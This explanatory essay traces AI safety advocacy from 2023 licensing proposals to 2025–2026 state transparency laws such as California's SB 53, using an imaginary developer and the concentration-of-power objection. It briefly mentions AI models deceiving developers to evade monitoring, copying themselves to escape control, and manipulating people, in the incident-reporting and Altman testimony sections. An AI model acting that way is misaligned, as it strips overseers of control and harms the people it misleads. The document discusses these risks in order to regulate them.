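# The shift of AI safety advocacy from licensing to transparency, 2023 to 2025

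## What licensing and transparency proposals ask of AI developers

AI safety advocates press governments to act against the most severe dangers of advanced AI, such as its use in making weapons of mass destruction or the loss of human control over AI systems. Their main request changed between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, prominent advocates wanted governments to require a licence to release the most powerful systems, or perhaps even to train them. By 2025 most safety organisations were backing bills that let companies proceed without permission if they published how they manage severe risks, reported serious failures and did not punish employees who raised concerns. California enacted such a law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026.

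These laws concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. All three states set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Licensing makes an activity illegal until a government body gives permission, which it can later withdraw. A transparency requirement legally obliges developers to publish or report information but lets them proceed without permission.

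### One developer about to release a model

Suppose a company called Holt, with revenue of $2 billion last year, has trained a model on 3 × 10^26 FLOP and wants to release it next month. Holt's own tests are ambiguous but suggest that the model might help an untrained person make a biological weapon. A rival's product comes out in six weeks. The table starts with the instrument that constrains Holt least.

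| Instrument | What Holt has to do | Who decides on release | If Holt refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Keep its own promises | Holt | Bad press |
| Disclosure | Publish its safety policy and a report on the model | Holt | A fine |
| Incident reporting | Tell the authorities about specified failures within a set time | Holt | A fine |
| Whistleblower protection | Leave workers who report dangers unpunished | Holt | The worker can sue |
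| Third-party audit | Let an independent body check its safety claims | Holt | A fine |
| Liability | Nothing in advance | Holt, with an eye to the courts | Damages, if harm follows |
| Binding standards | Meet safety rules that the government sets | Holt, within those rules | Fines, or an order to withdraw the model |
| Licensing | Apply, and wait for an answer | A government body | The release itself is illegal |
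| Prohibition | Stop | The legislature, in advance | Whatever penalty the ban carries |

The order is approximate, because a large award of damages could hurt Holt far more than a small fine for breaking a government standard, and real bills combine several instruments.

### Promises and publication

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies pledged to withhold models whose risks they judged unacceptable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, showed that a company can keep such a pledge when it withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 because the model was skilled at finding security flaws in software. It gave access only to a limited set of vetted organisations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of rules and commitments, points out that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another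 company might have decided differently. Holt might do so because a rival is six weeks behind it.

Disclosure laws make part of this mandatory. Under California's SB 53, a developer of Holt's size must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. By the day it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments of the model and their results. According to the official analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill sets no particular standards for any of this. Holt could therefore publish its ambiguous results and release the model the same day.

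Besides staying silent, Holt could break the law by making materially misleading statements about the risk or by violating its own framework. If Holt promised in its framework to hold back any model with this level of biological capability until certain safeguards work, an early release is a violation. But Holt can loosen the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is less than five hours of Holt's revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

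### News from inside the company

California gives Holt 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois allows 72 hours to report an incident that poses no such danger.

What a developer must report depends on how the law defines an incident. California requires Holt to report the theft of its model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's output, only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Holt must also report if the model deceives it to get around its monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and catastrophic risk materially increases, even if nobody is harmed.

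Whistleblower protection helps bring out facts that outsiders would not know to ask about. Suppose a biologist on Holt's testing team believes that managers toned down the published results. SB 53 bars Holt from punishing her for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If she sues over her dismissal and shows that her report contributed to it, Holt must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. These provisions cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, so a salesman with the same information would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

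### Auditors, courts and regulators

Illinois went further than California and New York. From January 2028, a developer like Holt must hire an independent auditor every year, according to the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether Holt has complied with the Illinois act and whether its internal controls are adequate, then describes each deviation. Holt has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. A developer that skips the audit can be penalized up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

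The auditor checks whether a company has complied with its framework. A company with an undemanding framework can pass, so passing does not certify that the model is safe.

According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 in the House of Representatives would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, license the auditors. Holt itself would not need a licence.

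Courts impose liability, usually after the damage is done. If an attacker used Holt's model, victims might sue, and a judge or jury might then consider whether Holt had taken reasonable care, which no official would have defined for Holt beforehand. The prospect of a lawsuit may make a company more cautious than any audit does, but this incentive is weaker for the largest disasters because a company cannot pay more than it owns. SB 53 does not create such a claim for victims. It fines companies for failing to publish or report, making misleading statements, or breaching their own frameworks, but not for harm alone.

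Under a "duty of care," a regulator judges whether developers are taking reasonable steps. In September 2026, senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof of such steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Holt would then have to justify itself before any harm occurred, but the standard it had to meet would be stated only in general terms.

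Binding standards replace the phrase with rules. A government body might specify which biological tests Holt must run and which results rule out release until safeguards reach a set strength. Holt would compare its results with the rule and, if it believed it complied, release the model without asking permission. If the regulator disagreed, it could fine Holt or order the model off the market. The European Union's AI Act partly takes this approach. It requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce their risks, but CSIS notes that the wording is broad and that the details are in a code of practice that companies sign voluntarily.

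### Permission and prohibition

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes enforcing standards, where a regulator acts after a breach, from licensing, where a developer needs approval first. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as Holt's is. Holt could still release its model under a disclosure law, but under licensing it would have to satisfy the agency before release.

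Lawmakers can require a licence for a company, a training run or a particular model. Under pre-deployment approval, which licenses a model's release, Holt submits its test results and the agency approves the release, rejects it or approves it with extra safeguards. If the law also required a licence for training, Holt would have to apply months earlier, before it had test results. The agency would instead review how well Holt guards against theft and how it assesses risk before a run begins. Advocates have drafted such laws in detail. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress on catastrophic AI risk, published *Model Legislation* (2024), which combined permits with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability and emergency powers.

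Some bills don't fit a single row of the table. The day California's governor signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress. It would bar Holt from releasing its model unless Holt took part in a federal testing programme and handed over whatever the energy secretary requested, including code, training data and weights. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day. This resembles a licence, but release would depend on participation, and the bill specifies no test result that would prevent release.

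Under a prohibition, Holt could not apply for a license to do the banned work. A ban might cover all training above some amount of computing power, or only superintelligence, in which case Holt's lawyers would first examine how the law defined it. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill, which does not ban superintelligence, defines it as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. The word "potentially" leaves room for dispute over which systems the definition covers.

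### Who counts as an advocate

"Safety advocates" here means three kinds of participant outside the AI companies: campaign groups such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, research institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and individual researchers who argue for particular policies. The boundaries of this category are unclear. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 to ask for binding federal standards. The signatories included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, which came to AI from consumer protection and family policy. Such groups are allies of the safety advocates, and their arrival may have changed what the coalition asks for.

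AI companies' positions should be considered separately from those of safety advocates, even though the two have sometimes agreed. OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023. In June 2026 it published a blueprint that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would write the state transparency laws into federal law and then preempt the states. Preemption means that federal law or policy overrides state law, so a weak federal law can displace a stricter state one. By September OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Anthropic supported SB 53, while several industry groups opposed it.

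A company that asks for regulation of itself and its competitors may sincerely think it necessary. It may also expect to bear the cost more easily than a smaller rival, or hope to avoid something worse, and outsiders can seldom tell which. Counting OpenAI as a safety advocate would make one company's change of strategy look like a change of mind among campaigners.

### The objection about power, and four readings of the shift

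The concentration objection is that a safety proposal would give a few companies or the state too much control over AI. Large firms can afford the lawyers and tests needed to get a licence, but newcomers may not be able to. An agency that depends on those firms for expertise may also come to serve them, which is known as regulatory capture. Even an agency that stays independent would have the power to decide who may build an important technology.

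Perhaps the critics' objection persuaded the advocates to shift from licensing to transparency. If so, they should say explicitly that the objection had merit, and they should not pursue licensing even when a friendlier legislature could pass it.

Support for the 2025 disclosure bills doesn't show whether advocates had accepted the objection to licensing or were making a tactical retreat. Advocates who still wanted licences would also have backed those bills after California's governor vetoed the more demanding SB 1047 in September 2024. But those making a tactical retreat would keep saying that transparency falls short, and would ask for more as soon as they could. A renewed call for licensing would be strong evidence that they had not accepted the objection. A call for binding standards would be weaker evidence, because standards don't require anyone to approve each developer or model,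 so someone who accepted the objection could still support them.

Advocates may also have changed their beliefs for reasons unrelated to power. For instance, they may have concluded that nobody yet knew which tests a licence should require and that governments needed information first. The dates matter most here. Doubts published before any political defeat are good evidence of a real change of belief, but doubts that first appeared a month after the veto could just as easily be tactical.

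The shift may also have happened because different people took over the work, while hardly anyone changed their mind. If so, new organisations should be leading the 2025 campaigns, and the individuals who called for licences in 2023 should still be calling for them elsewhere. One way to check is to compare names across successive lists of sponsors and signatories, though a new name does not always mean a new group. Encode Justice, which sponsored SB 53 in 2025, signed the Senate letter a year later as Encode AI.

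## The 2023 calls for an AI licensing agency

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned three witnesses about how Congress should regulate AI. They were Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT six months earlier; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing the reliability of systems like ChatGPT. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, told them he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to plead for regulation.

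### Altman's agency

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose if they were in charge for a day. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the hearing, Altman said he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He would also set safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape its developer's control. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, and independent auditors would judge whether it met the standards. Altman did not explain whether the agency would approve each release or whether passing the audit would be enough.

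When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing system could cover so vast a technology, Altman replied that he wanted licences for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, rather than for what models could do at the time. He was unsure how far off that was. Senator Jon Ossoff then asked how a law should define the systems it covers. Altman said the easiest way was to set a threshold of computing power and adjust it as algorithms improved, but he preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs, or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted a different framework for less capable models, so that start-ups, researchers and open-source developers could continue their work.

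The manipulation example fits poorly with the exemption for existing models. Earlier that morning, Altman had told Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns. A regulator who acted on that concern might have started with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

Altman's support for licensing was firmer in some of his statements than in others. In his opening remarks, he said only that the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing. He was even less definite in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), which suggested "licensing or registration requirements" above a crucial threshold of capabilities, along with incentives to comply. Registration can mean only telling the government that a model exists, so Congress could have followed that advice without requiring anyone to get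 permission. His clearest endorsement came when Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can just build a nuclear power plant and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman answered. He also readily agreed that the agency should be able to put a company out of business.

Licensing was also the moderate position that spring. An open letter signed by Marcus had called for a six-month pause in developing systems beyond GPT-4. Altman rejected a pause of fixed length and argued instead for audits and for safety standards that a model must meet before training. Less than a week after the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury, OpenAI went further and called for an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

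### Marcus, IBM and the senators' doubts

Marcus wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out on medicines. To get a licence, a developer would have to show outside scientists why the benefits of its product outweighed the harms. A monitoring agency would track products after release and have the power to recall them. He cared less about computing power than about reach, and wanted an independent review before a company released a product to 100 million people. His plan would have covered products already on the market, which Altman's scheme was meant to exempt.

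Montgomery disagreed with both of them about what the government should regulate. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, with the strictest rules for uses such as those affecting elections. Asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said, "I don't think so," arguing that existing regulators could act sooner on harms already happening. But when Graham pressed her on whether developers should need a licence, she answered, "some of them, potentially, yes." She later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

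Several people at the hearing objected that an agency could concentrate the industry in a few large companies, before outside critics had a written proposal to criticize. Senator Peter Welch, who favoured an agency, asked what could go wrong with one. Altman said it could slow American companies until China overtook them, or impose costs on small firms that only a company like his could bear. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, with rules that achieve little except to keep small competitors out. Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thought federal agencies usually ended up captured and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal, its Democratic chair, worried more about competence. He warned that company scientists would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and expertise.

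Booker asked Altman whether it was dangerous for a few companies to control the most advanced models. Altman saw "benefits and danger." The benefit was that the government would have fewer companies to supervise, though he also wanted enough developers for consumers to have a choice. Altman was the best-known corporate supporter of licensing, and anyone who suspected large companies of wanting licences to protect themselves could use what he told senators as evidence.

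Disclosure was much less contested. Blumenthal had opened by saying that Congress could "start with transparency," by which he meant requiring companies to test their systems, reveal known risks and give independent researchers access. At the end he asked the witnesses whether transparency, accountability and limits on use were a good starting point, and all three broadly agreed.

### Matheny's testimony in April

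Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND, asked the Senate for licensing before Altman did, at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on military uses of AI on 19 April 2023. Senator Joe Manchin asked what Congress should do differently this time, having failed to put guardrails on the internet early on. "I think we need a licensing regime," Matheny replied. He wanted it to cover the models that companies build, the computing power they use and the trained models they give away. He also wanted the government to be able to forbid the free sharing of models above a certain size and capability, and to demand guarantees of security before anyone deploys them.

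Matheny's reasons differed from Altman's. He worried that large models would help people make cyber weapons, biological weapons and disinformation, and he thought the model they used would most likely be one stolen from an American company or built with American chips. Licensing was partly a way to make developers protect their models from theft. Like Altman, he doubted that a pause would work, because he thought it would be close to impossible to verify internationally.

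Later in the same hearing, when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what the government could do in practice, Matheny proposed milder measures. The government could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report when and how they train very large models and where those models go. He also wanted to prevent the open release of models that adversaries could misuse. Defence contracts could require cloud-computing providers and AI developers to check who their customers are, and could also require developers to improve their cybersecurity. Matheny called these "pre-regulatory and regulatory steps," so he seems to have seen them as a beginning rather than a replacement for the licence. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same act to require reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked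 the order in January 2025.

Matheny's request matters to the larger question because he was not selling a model, so a company's motives do not explain it the way they might explain Altman's.

### Licensing as one option in *Frontier AI Regulation*

In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues published a far more detailed proposal than senators had heard. The 24 authors included researchers at policy institutes and universities and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Two of the six main contributors worked at OpenAI. According to a note on the first page, an author need not agree with every claim, and no employer has endorsed the paper. It is therefore better evidence of what specialists thought worth discussing than of what their organisations were campaigning for.

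"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed three building blocks for regulation. Governments would work with outside experts to develop safety standards for frontier models, regulators would get better information about what developers are doing, and some mechanism would make developers comply with the standards.

The second of these contains most of what advocates were asking for in 2025. Regulators could begin with voluntary disclosure, then require developers to disclose and report information as companies in other industries do. They could audit developers, directly or through third parties, and protect workers who take safety-critical information to the authorities. Elsewhere the paper suggested requiring companies to report serious accidents. The disclosure it proposed was mainly for regulators, and so less public than under the state laws that followed.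 To keep sensitive details from hostile actors, the paper advised collecting only what was necessary and showing it to few people.

"Frontier AI Regulation" described a series of increasingly strict tools for ensuring compliance. Companies could certify themselves, though the paper said this would probably not be enough for frontier models. A supervisory authority could publicly name offenders, fine them and, in the worst cases, shut them out of the market. The strictest tool was a licence, which the paper compared with the permissions that governments already require in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

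#### Release or development

A developer would get and keep a deployment licence by showing that it meets the safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that a licence to deploy would be enough for a model capable of large-scale harm, because such a model can do damage before its release. Thieves may steal it, or an insider may leak it. Developers also use models internally and give them to paid testers first, and they may never release some models. The paper gives the example of Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the model's weights, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

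Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested adding a development licence. Besides the security and risk checks that Holt would face before training, the licence could require a register of safety incidents. They acknowledged that governments less often require approval before development, but cited two precedents. Anyone who wants to fly an experimental aircraft in the United States needs a special certificate, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens have to register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

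#### The conditions for a licence

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that licensing is "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities," where there is evidence of potential large-scale harm and other approaches appear inadequate. They did not think the models of mid-2023 met this test, and warned that licensing them could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. In their view, governments could encourage standards and consider gathering more information straight away, and licensing might become appropriate later if models began to pose severe risks to public safety.

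Much of what a licensing agency would need did not exist yet. There was no comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and the available tests relied heavily on the judgment of whoever ran them. The paper conceded that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law, and some of its authors preferred a different one. It also raised the concern that a regulator with the power to list dangerous capabilities would keep adding to the list. Rushed rules might become entrenched before anyone understood the technology, or hinder safety research.

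Their draft standards suggest what an agency might eventually have checked. If tests reveal no severe risk but leave notable uncertainty, the developer may release the model but should monitor it closely for perhaps 12 months and keep its weights away from high-risk parties. If some uses would be dangerous and others safe, the developer needs strong safeguards against the dangerous ones, such as identity checks on customers. If it cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it should not release the model and should consider deleting it. Holt, the imaginary developer with ambiguous biological results, would fall somewhere between the first two cases and could easily disagree with the agency about which one applied.

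#### The warnings about power

The paper warns that even a regulator with enough expertise can strengthen established firms, and says governments should actively counter this when designing the rules. It suggests subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, powers to intervene when dominant companies abuse their position, and wide public access to low-risk systems. The measures it lists for reducing regulatory capture are waiting periods before officials may work for companies they regulated, staff rotation, and consultation with many different interest groups.

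They also worried that a government able to stop people from building or releasing AI might use that power for narrow political ends, and that a corrupt or authoritarian one certainly could. They called for checks and balances but did not design any or say who should hold the authority.

These warnings appeared when political support for licensing was near its peak, more than a year before the veto of SB 1047. Specialists sympathetic to licensing had already argued in 2023 that governments needed information before they could write good rules, so advocates who said the same in 2025 were not necessarily inventing an excuse for a defeat. The concentration objection is unlikely to have surprised these specialists, since they had considered it at length and kept licensing on the list anyway. If it later changed their minds, something must have made it seem more serious than it had in July 2023.

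### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley turned the spring's discussion into an outline for legislation in September 2023. Their Bipartisan Framework for a U.S. AI Act proposed an independent oversight body to run a licensing regime. Companies would have to register with it if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or used AI in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition.

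To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and would cooperate with other enforcers, including state attorneys general. Its staff would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules. A company would need permission to operate, but the outline did not specify what test result would stop a particular model from going on sale.

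The senators went further than the two proposals closest to theirs by naming GPT-4. Altman had said that he did not want licences for existing models, and Anderljung and colleagues had thought them premature. The outline also had no computing threshold to exempt smaller developers, though a full bill might have added one. As it stood, the most prominent licensing plan in Congress was also among the most open to the criticism that it would burden newcomers.

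Hawley's signature is a little surprising, given what he had said about agencies in May. But the framework included his own remedy, which would have let private individuals sue AI companies over harm, and its conflict-of-interest rules dealt with part of his complaint about capture. The senators also asked for disclosure of training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and for a public database of harmful incidents. Blumenthal continued to describe licensing and transparency as parts of one plan. At a September 2024 hearing with former AI company insiders, he told colleagues that the framework included "a licensing regime and transparency requirements" for companies doing high-risk AI development, according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press. Both senators returned to the subject with their 2025 bill on mandatory federal testing.

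### OpenAI changes its position

In 2023 licensing had support from the companies it would regulate, which is rare for a proposal for strict regulation. Anderljung and colleagues could cite both OpenAI's testimony and a policy blueprint that Microsoft had published that May. That support did not last. In its March 2025 suggestions to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI asked for a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI companies and for federal preemption of state laws, but not for a licensing agency.

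Altman testified in the Senate again on 8 May 2025, before the Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz, its Republican chairman, asked how harmful it would be for America to follow Europe in creating a heavy-handed system of prior government approval for AI, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous."

The two hearings are only roughly comparable. Cruz asked about a heavy-handed system, whereas Altman in 2023 had wanted one that exempted small developers and existing models. Cruz's comparison was also loose, because the EU's AI Act does not require developers to get government approval before releasing a general-purpose model. In both years Altman agreed with a senator who had made the expected answer fairly obvious. He had also already warned in 2023 that regulation might give China the lead.

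Even so, it is hard to read this as anything but a reversal. In 2023 Altman volunteered the ideas of a licensing agency and tests that models must pass before release, in answer to an open question from Kennedy. In 2025 he could have told Cruz that a narrow approval system for the most dangerous models was still a good idea. He had also said in 2023 that licences were for more powerful future systems. By May 2025 OpenAI's models were much closer to that description than GPT-4 had been, so his argument for licensing had become stronger even though he no longer supported it.

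His statements to the senators do not show whether he had changed his mind about the risks, was responding to a Congress and a White House hostile to regulation, or had never wanted the licence very much. Whatever his reason, safety advocates who still wanted a licensing law would now have to get it passed over the objections of the company that had done most to make the idea respectable.

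## The objection that licences would concentrate power

On 10 June 2023, less than a month after Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, the Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that governments could not enforce licences and that trying to would strengthen the largest companies. Other critics developed these arguments over the following months, and by 2025 some safety advocates were making parts of them too.

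### The critics' argument in 2023

Kapoor and Narayanan first argued that licensing would be hard to enforce. Someone who wants a model for malicious purposes could train one without applying for a licence, so a government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. That gets harder every year, because reaching a given capability keeps getting cheaper. Training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that a developer could train a model like Falcon, then among the best open-source language models, for less than $1 million. The cloud prices they listed imply roughly $0.8 million to $2.3 million before any bulk discount, but many organisations could afford even the higher sum. In their view, a threshold based on computing power would work for a few years at most.

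Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, which would create new dangers. Thousands of apps that run on one model share its security flaws. Employers who screen applicants with the same model may all reject the same person. A few developers would decide what chatbots may say, and could sway users' opinions. Those developers would also gain influence over policy, because they could dismiss outside critics as uninformed. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the lobbying for licences could be seen as regulatory capture.

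It is not obvious how a licence that nobody can enforce could shut competitors out. The two arguments are consistent only if licensing stops developers who obey the law, such as universities and start-ups, but misses those who don't, such as thieves and hostile governments.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard described that outcome a month later in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which began as a critical review of the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. His argument runs as follows:

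1. A general-purpose model can do harm, and no developer can guarantee otherwise, just as no manufacturer can build a computer that nobody could use to email a blackmail threat.
2. A regulator who insists on safety will therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People with the full model can do far more than people with the service. They can retrain it for new tasks, study its weights and use it to build its successor, so their lead grows.
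4. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, nobody without full access can compete. Rich companies and governments will train their own models, and others will steal them.
5. Large differences in power have historically led to violence and the subservience of whole societies.

Howard thinks licensing makes this worse because a newcomer would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing one. The board that granted permission would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world."

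Howard thought that if AI progress levelled off, licensing would be unnecessary and might lead to some regulatory capture, but society could live with that. He thought licensing would be seriously dangerous only if AI became as powerful as the advocates of licensing feared, so they cannot dismiss him for underrating the technology. But he also thought regulators had time to wait, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%, a figure that is hard to defend in late 2026.

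In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published that May, Howard, Narayanan and the philosopher Seth Lazar had already argued that the people who control technology have historically posed greater risks than the technology itself. In October 2023 Narayanan signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The statement warned that rushing towards "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power, but it did not mention licences, and its signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about how to manage open-source AI. They included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, and senior figures at Meta and Mistral AI, two companies that gave away model weights and had a commercial reason to oppose restrictions.

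These critics often combined three claims that need separate answers. They said that compliance costs favour established companies, that a regulator with discretion can choose which companies succeed, and that restricting models leaves their power with the few who have them.

### Compliance costs favour established companies

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), by lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, gives the most detailed version of the cost argument. It compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, drawing on evidence from industries that already require licences. One study it cites put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. Another found that makers of novel medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established firms. The paper concludes that licensing could concentrate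 economic power in a few large companies and that an onerous licence could amount to a partial ban.

The drug figure overstates the burden of a licence because it covers the whole cost of research and development, much of which a company would have to pay even without a regulator.

Advocates have a good answer to the cost argument, which is to license only the largest projects. Howard estimated that training GPT-4 cost perhaps $100 million. A company that can spend that much can also pay for safety tests, and most start-ups would never reach the threshold. The cost of computing power keeps out far more newcomers than applying for a licence would.

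A July 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have spared small firms in another way, by requiring licences only for platforms with very large sales and user numbers. Guha and colleagues replied that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a licence for dominant companies would have missed it.

A threshold based on computing power has a similar weakness. If it stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, smaller developers start to cross it. If the agency raises it to spare them, models with the capabilities that once justified licensing no longer need a licence.

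Waiting for approval may also hurt newcomers more than paperwork does. The Food and Drug Administration took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard drug application in 2018, down from 2.8 years for drug applications between 1986 and 1992. Holt, the imaginary developer, could lose its lead over its rival during even a short review, but it could keep selling its older models, while a start-up waiting for approval of its first model would have nothing to sell.

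This objection also applies to disclosure laws, though less strongly. Guha and colleagues warned that small developers may find disclosure harder than large ones do. When a presidential order required federal agencies to list their uses of AI, large agencies complied more easily than small ones. Guha and colleagues also cited a study in which compulsory publication of petrol prices softened competition by making it easier for sellers to coordinate. They still expected licensing to have greater side effects than disclosure. Securities law eases the burden on smaller companies by requiring less of them, and the state AI laws do the same with their revenue threshold.

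### A regulator with discretion can pick winners

An agency could exempt every small company and still treat the remaining applicants unfairly. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made this argument in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a July 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum used by many people in the AI safety community. The post consists mainly of short fictional scenes. In one, a small group asks a new safety agency for permission to use computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work internally. The agency refuses without explanation, while approving huge training runs for the leading AI companies and defence contractors.

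This can happen without anyone at the agency being corrupt. The application form suits the requests that large companies make, and officials have known those companies for years and regard them as national assets. One character explains that a broad coalition with incompatible goals created the agency, so it is a mistake to expect it to try to prevent extinction. In another scene, outdated rules require a company's safety team to spend its time fixing a model's trouble with recognising some faces, so the team has to neglect capabilities that worry it much more.

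1a3orn presented the scenes more as illustrations of patterns than as predictions. The scenes show how a licensing agency could go wrong, but not how often one would. The post mentions real examples only briefly, such as exemptions in American environmental law that speed up oil and gas projects but don't cover many similar renewable projects. Even so, it gave safety advocates a reason to worry about licensing based on their own concern about extinction. Howard and the Princeton critics asked them to weigh extinction against other dangers, whereas 1a3orn argued that regulation might make extinction more likely.

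Congress could guard against arbitrary licensing decisions by requiring an agency to publish its criteria, decide by a deadline, give written reasons and defend refusals in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the legal risks of model licensing, points out that administrative law would constrain such an agency. Procedural due process would also require the government to clearly define when developers acquire a legal interest in their models.

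Those safeguards work best when the agency has a test that settles most cases. Guha and colleagues doubted that regulators could write one. A crash test imitates the accidents that cars have, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer finishes it. Developers also update their models often, so an agency would have to decide which changes require a new application. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, likewise concluded that approval rules modelled on those for drugs would fit frontier AI badly if applied simplistically. With results as ambiguous as Holt's, the decision would depend on an official's judgment however carefully Congress wrote the procedure. The Center for AI Policy faced this problem in 2024, when it had to decide how much discretion its model bill should give permit officials.

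Events in 2026 gave the objection some support. A Lawfare analysis of the US government's review of new models that year described unknown standards, obscure rules and contested legal authority. It said that passing the review might depend on good relations with the government at least as much as on safety, but accepted that some form of government review will probably be necessary. A defender of licensing could add that officials had this discretion even though Congress had never passed a licensing law, and that a statute with published standards might have restrained them.

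Disclosure laws largely avoid the problem of concentrated power because they don't let officials decide whether a model can be released. California's attorney general can still choose which companies to sue under SB 53. A hostile attorney general could harass a developer with lawsuits, but the developer could keep selling its model while it defended itself.

### Restricting models leaves their power with a few holders

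Howard's main concern would remain even if licences were free and the agency perfectly fair. A government that keeps dangerous models from most people deliberately leaves them with a few. In 1a3orn's last scene, the law forbids training models above a certain amount of computing power without a licence, and useful open-source models disappear. The three largest corporations, all of them AI companies, come to make more than half of everything manufactured in the United States and dictate policy to the government.

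How much a licence would add to the concentration of power depends on its conditions. In 2023 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the most capable models, mainly because hardly anyone else could afford to train them. An agency that only required such companies to test their models and guard the weights would not have much reduced the number of organisations with capable models. Forbidding developers to publish weights would have had a larger effect, because published weights are the main way that outsiders get full access to a model they could not afford to train.

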